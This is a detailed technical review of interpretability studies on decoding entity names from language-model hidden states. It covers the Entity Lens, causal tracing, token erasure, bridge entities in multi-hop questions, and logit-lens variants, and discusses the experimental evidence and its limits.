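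"Yangon" and "John Major" both name the right entity, and "John Major" is more specific than the original. Because exact match counts such answers as wrong, it gives a lower bound on how often the right entity is recovered. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues studied five models in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* and found that the hidden states of different mentions of one entity tend to form clusters, so it is not surprising that a hidden state at one name can lead to another name for the same entity.

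However, the bound may be fairly close to the true value. Two of the 20 failures name the right entity, or three counting "WAWRZAWA", which resembles "Warszawa", the Polish name for Warsaw. If the sample is typical, accepting such answers would raise the score from 64% to 68% or 69%, though 20 examples are too few for a precise estimate.

The scrambled names suggest that the vector sometimes holds pieces of the spelling without their correct order. "GLIS" has all the letters of "IGLS", a winter sports venue in Austria, and "Hlad" has all those of "Lahd". Capital letters may contribute to the problem, even for a familiar name like "WARSAW", because tokenisers often split a word differently when its capitalisation changes. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "Hawaii", which Llama 2's tokeniser splits into two tokens with a capital H and four without.

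In the last group, the model often gets the nationality and field right but the person wrong. Mancini was an Italian footballer, and Mazzone was an Italian football manager. Bjørndalen and Dæhlie are both Norwegian skiers, one in biathlon and the other in cross-country. The hidden state may contain these attributes without enough detail to identify the person. Part of the resemblance could also come from spelling, since "Bjorn" appears in "Bjorndalen" and "chang" in "Wenchang".

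These errors are the most dangerous for anyone using the method on texts where the answer is unknown. A reader would suspect that "WAWRZAWA" is wrong, but "Carlo Mazzone" is the name of a real person who would fit in an article about Italian football, and nothing in the output indicates a mistake. Fourteen of the 20 failures, those in the last two groups, are well-formed names that refer to something else or to nobody in particular. If that proportion holds for all failures, about a quarter of the names that Phi-2 decodes without context are wrong in this way.

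The probability the model assigns to a decoded name might help identify such errors. Researchers could check on CoNLL-2003 whether low-probability names are wrong more often and, if so, discard such names in other texts. Morand and colleagues do not report this check, so users of the method have no measured threshold for deciding which names to trust.

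## Which tokens and layers hold the entity

Almost all the scores so far come from last-token states. Researchers had evidence for reading that token before Morand and colleagues began decoding names, but most of it concerned facts about an entity, such as where a building stands. Other vectors work better for recovering the name itself.

### Why researchers read the last token

Under left-to-right attention, a model can't combine the whole name before the name's last token. Every later token also has access to the whole name, so it takes experiments to show that the information gathers at the name's last token.

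Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the hidden states that matter when a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and save all hidden states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name, which makes the correct answer much less likely.
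3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one of the saved hidden states, and measure how far the probability of the correct answer recovers.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27% to 8.5%. Restoring only the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the drop. The MLPs contributed most of this recovery. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs at that token, over ten neighbouring layers, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

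Some names were exceptions. The state at "Windows" was decisive for recalling who makes "Windows Media Player", and the state at "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", mattered for recalling the location of "Mitsubishi Electric". In both names, the first word already identifies the company. Feucht and colleagues similarly note that a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff". Reading only the last token could miss where the model looks up such an entity.

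*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The tracing again points to the last token of the subject, in the early to middle layers, with MLPs contributing most. Such models generally let every position attend in both directions, so even the first token of a name could collect information from the rest. The direction of attention may therefore not fully explain why the last token matters.

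Causal tracing identifies which state matters but not what it contains. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined this content by multiplying hidden states by the output matrix, as in the logit lens. They took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". At the last token of the subject, the share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was much lower at the first token of the name and at the token after the name, even though the position after the name also had access to the whole name.

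Little of this information comes from the embeddings. Decoding the average of a name's embeddings gave only 4% related tokens in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. When Geva and colleagues cancelled the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at the last token in GPT-2, the share of related tokens fell by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. In the process they call subject enrichment, early MLPs add many attributes of the entity to the last-token state, and attention later extracts the one needed to complete the prompt. Work on recovering related entities still starts from this token, including *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026).

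Morand and colleagues present their 64% exact match as a challenge to the assumption that the last-token state captures the full meaning of an entity. Their result is compatible with the findings of Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues, who did not test whether that state contains the name. A state that encodes "quarterback" and "NFL" may be enough to answer questions about Montana's sport but not to recover the name "Montana". Errors such as decoding "Roberto Mancini" as "Carlo Mazzone" seem to fit this explanation.

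### How a model joins the pieces

Kaplan and colleagues, whose test of multi-token words resembles name decoding, also studied how the last-token state comes to represent a whole word. To check first whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes words from nonsense, they made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 real words, keeping typical endings such as "ing" in place. They then classified each last-token state by the four most similar states in a labelled training set. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13. It was only 61% at the second-to-last token of longer words, so the distinction mostly emerges once the word is complete.

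Next they split words that have their own token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", so that they could compare the hidden states with the embedding of the whole word. In more than 80% of cases, the layer 15 state at the final piece was closer to the embedding of the correct word than to any other embedding. When they introduced typos instead, the model arrived at the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

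The model joins the pieces of a word in two stages. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the pieces before it, and then this attention drops by up to 90%. Some MLP outputs then begin to resemble the embedding of the whole word, a few layers before the hidden state does. Busigin and Pinter found the same split in roles when they copied attention and MLP outputs between runs.

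To test whether these MLP outputs are necessary, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed only the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, in about 5% of the layers (one or two of 32). The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little effect.

The same experiment with country names used the prompt "The capital of [country] is", with each name split into two tokens. Llama-2-7B gave the right capital in 88% of cases. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, and removing those that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model therefore seems to use the joined representation to answer. But these names are all normally single tokens, so they were probably common in its training data, and the results might differ for rare surnames.

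### What happens to the original tokens

Probing results from Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model loses information about an entity's individual tokens while combining them into a single representation. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, with a separate probe for each layer and each token to be predicted (the current one, the next one, or one of the three before it). They then applied the probes to the last tokens of subjects in 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7B completes correctly.

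Feucht and colleagues write on their project page that they had expected the opposite of this loss of token information, which was pronounced by around layer 10. The loss also appeared at the ends of names in Wikipedia articles and of about 80,000 ordinary multi-token words. They call it token erasure, and it roughly coincides with the subject enrichment that Geva and colleagues described.

Erasure seems to depend on the joining of tokens. When a subject is a single token, the probes still recover the word before it almost every time. The loss is also much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name. This counts against the explanation that the probes had seen too few names in training, because then they should have failed at those tokens as well.

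To list the units that a model has learned, which they call its implicit vocabulary, Feucht and colleagues compute an erasure score for each sequence of n tokens:

ψ = [δ(last, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that the probes at token t assign to the correct token at position t + i. The sums run over all tokens t in the sequence and over i = −1 and −2. The sign is plus if the token at t + i is in the sequence and minus if it comes before the sequence. The first term raises the score when the probes at the last token assign less probability to that token at layer 9 than at layer 1.

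For "Star Wars", n = 2. If the probabilities of "Wars" and "Star" both fall by 0.7 at "Wars", and those of the three predictions about words before the name fall by 0.1 each, the score is (0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3) / 5 = 0.22. Subtracting the falls for earlier words penalises fragments of names. "Calgary" consists of "Cal", "g" and "ary", so if the probability of "Cal" also falls, the fragment "gary" scores lower.

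A program scores every possible sequence in a document, then picks sequences from the highest score to the lowest, skipping any that overlap with one it has already picked. The vocabulary list consists of the multi-token sequences it picks more than once across all documents. Feucht and colleagues obtained 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7B and 892 for Llama-3-8B from 500 Wikipedia articles.

For Llama-2-7B, about 31% of the sequences were multi-token words and 14% were names. The top of the list includes "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic", but also "carries", "intermittently" and the fragment "enn State". The method found less than 2% of the multi-token words and names in the articles, so the model may still treat a name as a unit even if it is missing from the list. Feucht and colleagues studied only known entities. They suggest that the score might indicate how familiar a model is with a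 name. That would be useful for decoding, but it would need to be tested on obscure and invented names.

### Averaged and cleaned vectors

Morand and colleagues compared last-token states with two alternatives, using Phi-2. The simpler one is to average the hidden states of all n tokens in the mention:

z̄(ℓ) = (1/n) Σₜ h(t, ℓ)

At the embedding layer, this raises exact match without context from 33% to 51%. The average of the embeddings reflects every piece of the name but not their order, since "Eif", "fel" and " tower" have the same average in any sequence. For example, Phi-2 decoded "ITALY" as "YALIT", apparently the pieces "IT", "AL" and "Y" in reverse. For many names the model can presumably recover the order, because only one arrangement gives a name from its training data.

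The last-token states of the middle layers reach 64%, more than this average, even though each comes from a single position. Morand and colleagues conclude that such a state is more than a sum of tokens, and that later layers may encode the tokens' relative positions. The order could also come from the model's memory. Scrambled answers such as "GLIS" for "IGLS" suggest that some middle-layer states don't preserve the order.

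Averaging also helps in later layers, possibly because of token erasure. If the last token identifies the entity while the earlier tokens still carry more of their own identity, an average would combine both kinds of information and make names easier to spell, especially rare names the model can't recall. But the evidence for erasure comes from Llama models, and nobody has yet checked for it in Phi-2.

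The other alternative is to transform the vector before inserting it, using a trained linear map:

C(z) = Wz + b

Morand and colleagues call this cleaning, because a hidden state also contains information about the surrounding sentence, which could interfere with decoding. Cleaning improves exact match for both last-token and averaged vectors, with and without context. They infer that the map removes features unrelated to the entity or strengthens relevant ones.

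The improvement has at least two other possible explanations. One is that the map learns something about the names in the training data. For Phi-2, W and b have about 6.6 million parameters, so the map, unlike a task vector, may be large enough to memorise names that occur in both the training and test data. Separate scores for names absent from the training data would show how serious this problem is.

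The map may also translate hidden states from later layers into a form the first layer can process more easily. Kaplan and colleagues did this deliberately when they added whole words to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary. They fitted an orthogonal map from a layer's hidden states to the embeddings. An orthogonal map can only rotate or reflect vectors, so it cannot remove information. If an orthogonal map improved decoding in Phi-2 as much as the cleaning map does, the improvement would be due to translation.

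Morand and colleagues used 50 examples to train a linear map from the vectors of landmarks to the vectors of their countries, then decoded the mapped vectors into names. At best, this gave the correct country in 74% of cases. Averaged or cleaned vectors did worse than plain last-token states.

This fits how enrichment works, since the state at "Eif" can hardly contain facts about the tower, and averaging it in dilutes the facts at " tower". Cleaning optimises the vector only for writing out a name, so it can lose the information that the tower is in France. Averaging or cleaning is therefore better for recovering a name, while the plain last-token state is better for studying what the model has retrieved about an entity.

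A name decoded from an averaged vector is also weaker evidence about the model's own processing, because Phi-2 doesn't normally compute this average at any position. Its later layers can access the information by attending to all the tokens of a name, but it's spread over several vectors.

### How the vector builds up across layers

Morand and colleagues looked for a single layer that completes the representation of an entity, which would tell researchers where to read it, but did not find one. They first used cosine similarity to compare the last-token state of a name with the outputs of all attention and MLP components, and no component stood out. They then set the output of one component at a time to zero and measured how much the last-token state changed. No single component outside the first layer made a noticeable difference.

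They conclude that the representation builds up gradually and with much redundancy. They suggest that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, may have encouraged models to develop redundant mechanisms.

This is plausible, but removing components one at a time can't show that none of them matter. If several early MLPs add similar information, the others can compensate for the loss of one, so the group may be essential even though no single MLP is. Meng and colleagues also found negligible effects when they restored the output of a single MLP or attention component, which is why they restored ten at a time. Geva and colleagues likewise cancelled ten consecutive layers to get their 88% drop.

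Cosine similarity is also a crude measure here. Much of a hidden state is unrelated to which entity it represents, so the vector could stay almost the same while losing the part that distinguishes Mancini from Mazzone. Kaplan and colleagues measured whether the correct word could still be recovered, and found that removing one or two well-chosen MLP outputs usually prevented recovery. They chose the layers separately for each word. If the crucial layer also varies from name to name, averaging over many names would make every layer look unimportant. A more informative test would remove components from Phi-2 and then try to decode the name.

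The best layer to read also depends on the method. In Llama-2-7B, Kaplan and colleagues recovered multi-token words best from layers 5 to 7, but artificially split words were closest to their original embeddings around layer 15. In Phi-2, which also has 32 layers, Morand and colleagues found names easiest to decode from the middle layers. Kaplan and colleagues used the same English prompt for every layer, while Morand and colleagues trained a task vector for each one, which may partly compensate for differences between layers. So the earlier peak for words doesn't show that models finish representing words sooner than names.

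Recovery gets worse in the last layers for both words and names. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model is switching by then from representing the current word to predicting the next one. This would fit the model's task, since the final hidden state at " tower" is only used to predict what comes after "Eiffel tower".

### What a vector can store and what it normally stores

Morand and colleagues could optimise an input vector to make the model write almost any mention, so lack of capacity does not explain why the last-token state often lacks the full name. They used the task vector from decoding without context, repeated the optimisation several times and averaged the resulting vectors, hoping to isolate the minimum information the model needs to produce a name.

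The experiment helps interpret failures. Suppose the model writes "Ingrid Bjørnson" when the hidden state comes from "Gunn Margit Andreassen". If an optimised vector can make the frozen model, with its task vector, write the correct name despite its rarity, the problem must be in the hidden state. The hidden state either lacks the necessary information or holds it in a form that the first layers can't use.

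The optimised vector for "Mandelbrot" does not show that the model would ever store the name this way, because it may be very different from any hidden state that occurs when the model reads text. Comparing it with real hidden states at the name's final "t" would show whether they have anything in common.

Morand and colleagues contrast language models with sentence embedding models. A language model can attend to the earlier tokens of a name, whereas a sentence embedding model compresses a whole text into one vector that preserves nearly all of its tokens.

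## Recovering entities the text does not name

If a decoder returns "Mandelbrot" for the hidden state at the end of "Mandelbrot", the vector may hold little more than a trace of the tokens the model has just read. A name that the text never uses must come from what the model learned in training, so decoding it could reveal an inference or a recalled fact. However, decoding sends the vector through the whole model again, and this second run may do part of the inferring. Getting "Eiffel Tower" from a hidden state at "landmark" therefore does not by itself show that the model made the connection while reading the sentence.

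### The grid for "The City of Lights iconic landmark"

Morand and colleagues demonstrate the Entity Lens on this phrase with Phi-2. They decode each token's hidden state without context, using the task vector trained for that layer:

| After layer | The | City | of | Lights | iconic | landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | U.S. News & World Report | City | the United States of America | Lights | Giants | Hague |
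| 6 | P-1 | City | City | City of Lights | iconic | iconic landmark |
| 11 | The | City | City of | Paris, the City of Light | iconic | iconic landmark |
| 21 | B. | City | City of | City of Lights | iconic | landmark |
| 26 | M | City | City of | Paris | Paris | landmark |
| 32 | The | The City | City of | Paris | Eiffel Tower's iconic | Eiffel Tower |

Of these 36 cells, 23 only repeat words from the phrase. Six name Paris or the Eiffel Tower, and the other seven are unrelated to either.

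"Paris" is only another name for the city, which the phrase mentions by its nickname. Decoding the hidden state at "Lights" gives "Paris" after layer 11, the nickname after layer 21 and "Paris" again after layer 26. Each layer has its own task vector, so these changes don't mean that the model stopped representing Paris in between.

"Eiffel Tower" is the more interesting result because the phrase describes the tower without naming it. The state at "landmark" still decodes to "landmark" after layers 21 and 26, and decodes to "Eiffel Tower" only after layer 32. If the decoding run had derived the name from the general idea of a landmark in Paris, it might have done so for the earlier layers too. This suggests that the first run added the name in its later layers, though the change of task vector could also explain the difference.

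The unrelated answers are mostly at the first token or in the embedding row, where the vector can't contain anything about the rest of the phrase. A careful user could discount those cells, but "Hague" for the embedding of "landmark" looks about as plausible as "Eiffel Tower" to someone who doesn't know the answer. The tool returns one string for every cell, without a confidence score or any way to indicate that there is no entity.

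Morand and colleagues call the tool a preliminary demonstration and show its output for only two sentences, too few to tell how often a decoded name is correct when the text does not contain it. Researchers could measure this using texts in which annotators have linked words like "her" to the person they refer to. They would decode the hidden state at "her" and compare the result with the person's name.

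### Current entity or forecast of the next words

The final hidden state is used only to predict the next token, so a name decoded from it may be a prediction of what comes next. The grid also includes the logit lens output, which at the last layer is the model's actual prediction. At the word "iconic", this prediction is "E", probably the first token of "Eiffel". The odd answer "Eiffel Tower's iconic" therefore seems to combine the predicted name with the current word.

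At "Lights" the model predicts "is" as the next token, so decoding "Paris" there is better evidence that the hidden state identifies the city. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model might be predicting "is Paris", and Pal and colleagues showed that hidden states can reveal tokens beyond the next one. "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark" is similarly ambiguous. It could be the building the words describe, or the continuation in "landmark, the Eiffel Tower".

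Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found evidence that late layers carry information about an entity mainly when that information is the next word to be predicted. They tried to read an athlete's sport from GPT-J's hidden state at the last token of the athlete's name. With prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", this worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then became much less accurate. When the sport came directly after the name, accuracy kept improving in the later layers.

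By this standard, "Paris" after layer 11 is better evidence than "Eiffel Tower" after layer 32 of an entity that the model associates with the current words. A forecast is still informative, since the model must have identified the landmark the phrase describes to predict its name. But such a cell does not show that the model represents the tower whenever its input describes it.

### Who "the latter" is

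In the second sentence, "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", the decoder returns "Mandelbrot" at "latter" for the embedding and all six layers shown. Morand and colleagues take this as a sign that the model links "latter" to the right man.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the states were decoded with context, so the second run could work out who "the latter" is from the sentence alone. The embedding row suggests that this or something even simpler happens. The embedding of "latter" contains no information about this sentence, yet the decoder already answers "Mandelbrot". It gives the same answer for the embeddings of "meet", the comma, "the" and "tells", so it may simply default to the second name when the vector doesn't indicate either.

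In later layers, decoding the other words gives different answers, such as "Meeting" for "meet" and "Gaston Julia" for "the" after layer 11, so the steady "Mandelbrot" at "latter" could still reflect what the model takes the word to refer to. An easy check would be to replace "latter" with "former", which should change the answer to "Gaston Julia". Decoding without context would show whether the hidden state itself carries the name.

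### From a landmark to its country

Researchers can also look for an absent entity that stands in a known relation to the one in the text. Hernandez and colleagues approximate such relations with an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant:

R(s) = βWs + b

Here s is an earlier layer's hidden state at the last token of the subject, such as "Miles Davis". R(s) approximates the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet", after "Miles Davis plays the". Hernandez and colleagues computed W, rather than training it, by averaging the Jacobian, which describes how small changes in s change the final state, over eight example subjects. This average underestimates the size of the changes, so the factor β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, scales it up.

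For almost half of the 47 relations tested on GPT-J, the linear map gave the same first token as the full model in more than 60% of cases. It did worst where the answers are names of people or companies, which seriously limits its use for recovering people the text does not name. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method matched the model in more than 6% of cases, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly when asked.

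Where the maps work, they can recover an answer that is in neither the text nor the output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then begin the sentence a third time. The model's first choice was correct for 2% of 11,891 such prompts, while applying the map to the state at the last mention of the subject gave the correct answer for 54%. However, these maps convert any country into its capital. The result therefore shows that the state identifies England well enough for the map to produce "London", but not whether the model itself had retrieved "London" in that run.

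Morand and colleagues trained their map from landmarks to countries instead of computing it from the model. Its 74% exact match score is for whole names, whereas Hernandez and colleagues scored only the first token. Rohweder and colleagues point out that 29 of the 69 university names in the same collection of relations begin with "University", so a map can score well on the first token without identifying any of them. The difference matters less for countries, because a name like "France" is a single token.

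Both the landmark's vector and the map could contribute to the 74%. Rohweder and colleagues split the maps of Hernandez and colleagues into a constant b, which is the same for every subject, and a subject term βWs. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they swapped the subject terms between the capital map and the largest-city map. The constant for capitals combined with the subject term for largest cities gave the capital for 12 countries, as many as the intact map. The constant alone gave the capital for none. So the constant mostly determines what kind of answer the map gives, while the subject's vector determines which answer of that kind.

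The map can still succeed with very little information from the subject when there are few possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues found that maps from first names to genders do better than one would expect from how prominent gender is in the vectors, since there are only two possible answers. For sports, the constant alone was right for 6 of 24 athletes. The 74% for landmarks should therefore be compared with the score for always naming the most common country. Testing landmarks in countries absent from the 50 training pairs would also help, because a map that only chooses between countries in those pairs would fail on them.

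Finally, the subject's vector may identify the wrong entity. When Rohweder and colleagues applied their type-specific entity lens to the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token was "whistlebl". They attribute this to a law firm called Thommessen that is known for its work on whistleblowing. A map from the subject's vector to nationality or employer could then give the correct answer for the law firm instead of the actor.

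### Bridge entities in two-step questions

An entity that appears in neither a question nor its answer can connect the two, and is then called the bridge entity. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", a model would naturally first identify John Lennon. But it might skip that step, for instance if its training data often mention the song and Yoko Ono together.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models on them. For each model, they removed the questions it still answered correctly when they deleted either the song or the words "the performer of". They then compared the questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite being able to answer each step separately.

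To look for the bridge entity, they took the hidden state at the end of the first step, here "Imagine". They decoded it with Patchscopes, a method that inserts the state into a different prompt and has the model describe it. They searched for the final answer in the same way at the last token of the question. The table gives the share of questions for which each name appeared, with the average layer of its first appearance in brackets:

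| Model | Bridge entity, question answered correctly | Bridge entity, question answered wrongly | Correct final answer, question answered correctly | Correct final answer, question answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% (8.9) | 41% (9.1) | 73% (16.2) | 47% (17.5) |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% (7.7) | 48% (7.4) | 71% (16.9) | 33% (16.9) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% (8.9) | 46% (11.9) | 74% (13.5) | 40% (17.2) |
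| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% (27.1) | 57% (29.2) | 86% (30.7) | 50% (35.9) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% (5.4) | 78% (4.9) | 80% (14.1) | 65% (13.6) |
| Pythia 12B | 73% (5.0) | 61% (6.3) | 77% (13.5) | 52% (17.2) |

In most models, the bridge entity appears well before the final answer, which is consistent with a two-step computation. But it is nearly as easy to decode when the model gets the question wrong. The correct final answer can also be decoded in 33% to 65% of the questions the model answers incorrectly. Finding a name in a hidden state therefore does not show that the output will depend on it.

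The model probably identifies the bridge entity at later layers than the table lists. Biran and colleagues inserted each state at every layer of the decoding run and generated three texts per insertion, or about 3,000 texts per question for a model with 32 layers. They counted one text with the right name as a success. Even if a state contains only "Imagine" and "performer", the decoding run itself could identify John Lennon in the many layers that follow an early insertion.

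It is also unclear how much the word "performer" contributes to decoding "John Lennon" at "Imagine". Geva and colleagues found that early layers add many attributes of an entity to the hidden state at its last token, whatever the question. The name might therefore be decodable there in almost any sentence about the song. Biran and colleagues say they did not examine how the relations enter the computation. They could check whether "performer" matters by decoding "Imagine" in a question about, for example, the song's release year.

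They attribute the wrong answers to timing. If a model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may lack the knowledge of whom he married. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on average when the answer was wrong. To test the explanation further, they took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer and let the model continue. This "back-patching" produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the models had answered incorrectly.

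That range is an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve, since Biran and colleagues counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such pairs, and some might succeed only because the intervention disturbs a wrong answer. Testing the same number of random disturbances would show how often this happens. *Back Attention (2025)* raises another objection, citing several studies in which higher layers also store knowledge. The late layers may therefore store information about Lennon's marriage and still fail for a different reason.

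### Longer chains and failed second steps

Later studies have put more effort into excluding shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, left out questions whose first entity and answer might have occurred together in the training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning (2024)* describes the stricter method of fine-tuning models on invented facts. The models, including GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. They could not have memorised the answers to these mixed questions from ordinary text, so their success is good evidence that models sometimes take both steps.

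Whether language models take the steps in order is less certain. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity of two-step questions first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-step questions the order reversed, with the answer at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. GPT-J did not show this reversal on average, but it answered only 42 of the four-step questions correctly.

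Liu and colleagues suggest that the last words of a question can trigger an early, intuition-like recall of the answer. This is plausible, but a decoder could produce the same pattern by guessing. If a question ends by asking for a continent, for example, the decoder could name the right one without any information about the chain. The researchers acknowledge that texts decoded from early layers are noisy and may contain the right entity by accident. The reversal in Llama 3 remained after they filtered the texts, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it, but good guesses still could.

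The clearest evidence for the opposite problem, in which a model identifies the bridge entity but can't use it, comes from a small model. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts and some two-step questions. Using the logit lens, they found the bridge entity by layer 5. The model learned to answer new questions if the second fact had been the second step of a training question, but if it had seen that fact only on its own, it failed however long they trained it.

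They argue that the upper layers never need to look anything up when a fact occurs on its own, because the lower layers have already found the answer. The upper layers learn only to convert it into an output. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to work on hidden states of entities, without any further two-step questions, the model did much better on the questions it had failed. A decoder could therefore return the right bridge entity for a whole class of questions that this model always gets wrong. Large models may differ, but the same problem would explain many of the wrong answers that Biran and colleagues studied.

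### Names decoded at meaningless tokens

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions without writing out any reasoning. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) report in *Reading Between the Dots* that 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3 …") before the answer raised its accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. Filler tokens are a good place to look for entities the text does not name, because a token such as a dot doesn't itself suggest a name.

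Brauer and colleagues studied two open models much larger than those above, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the model must give a letter in an unnamed word, such as the last letter of the name of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The model has to identify Chandigarh without writing it. Adding filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 61% to 70%.

Brauer and colleagues then applied the logit lens to every filler token in the upper half of the layers. They subtracted each decoded token's average probability over all questions from its probability, to remove tokens that are always likely, and added up the remainders. For the questions DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, one of the two highest-ranked word tokens matched the hidden city or chemical element in 67% of cases, counting matches in Chinese. When they gave the top 50 tokens to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked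 what DeepSeek V3 had been reasoning about, the right name was among its first two guesses in 93% of cases.

The second figure partly reflects what Claude knows. Brauer and colleagues examined this on a different task, in which DeepSeek V3 had to add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Claude identified both numbers in 82% of cases. When they replaced the correct numbers in the list with random ones, Claude still identified both in 39%, presumably by working them out from words like "tungsten". They conclude that Claude selects from the candidates in the list, but this seems to be true of only about half its successes. For the capital of Haryana, Claude could similarly infer "Chandigarh" from a token that names the state, even if the list contains no part of the city's name.

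## Comparison with the logit lens and related projections

Morand and colleagues' Entity Lens decodes a name by running the whole model a second time. The logit lens and its successors instead multiply the hidden state by one or two matrices to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. This takes much less compute, and a matrix is less able than a 32-layer model to infer a name that the hidden state doesn't contain. However, these projections return single tokens, and most names have several.

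### The logit lens

The logit lens treats a hidden state h from an intermediate layer as though it came from the last one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

Here W is the model's output matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before W. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) describes the result as the token the model would output if all remaining layers added nothing. After the last layer, the result is the model's actual prediction.

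The logit lens assumes that a direction has the same meaning in the middle of the network as at the output. A model need not satisfy this assumption, because only its last layers have to match the output matrix. Earlier layers can store "France" along any direction that later layers can process.

A toy model shows what can go wrong. Its hidden states have two numbers, its vocabulary has three tokens, and it does no rescaling. The hidden state in a middle layer is (1, 3). The remaining layers turn every state a quarter turn clockwise, from (x, y) to (y, −x), so this one ends up at (3, −1). A token's score is the product of its row in the output matrix with the state:

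| Token | Row in the output matrix | Score from (1, 3) | Score from (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Spain | (0, 1) | 3 | −1 |
| is | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 |

The logit lens uses the first column of scores and gives "Spain" a probability of 67%, against 9% for "France". But the model's final output gives "France" a probability of 87%. A lens that applies the quarter turn before the output matrix correctly ranks "France" first. The residual stream doesn't prevent the problem, since the layers produce the turn by adding (2, −4) to the state.

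*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) summarises earlier findings that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, favours certain tokens, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

### Two ways to correct it

The tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, learns the correction. It adds an affine map for each layer:

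tuned lens(h) = softmax(W(Ah + b))

Training chooses A and b to minimise how much the probability distribution from this readout differs from the model's final prediction, as measured by KL divergence (*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, 2026). For Phi-2, each layer's map would be as large as the cleaning map of Morand and colleagues, and therefore much larger than a task vector. In tests on models of up to 20 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues found the tuned lens more reliable and less biased than the logit lens.

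However, the tuned lens treats the model's final prediction as the right description of what a hidden state contains. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", a middle layer might represent Japan, while the output is "Tokyo". The lens is trained to produce "Tokyo" even from a state that so far identifies only the country.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, computes the correction from the model instead of training it:

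Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, ℓ) over prompts, tokens t and tokens t′ ≥ t

The derivative is a matrix that describes how a small change in the hidden state at token t would change the final hidden state at the same or a later token, t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text to get J. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix.

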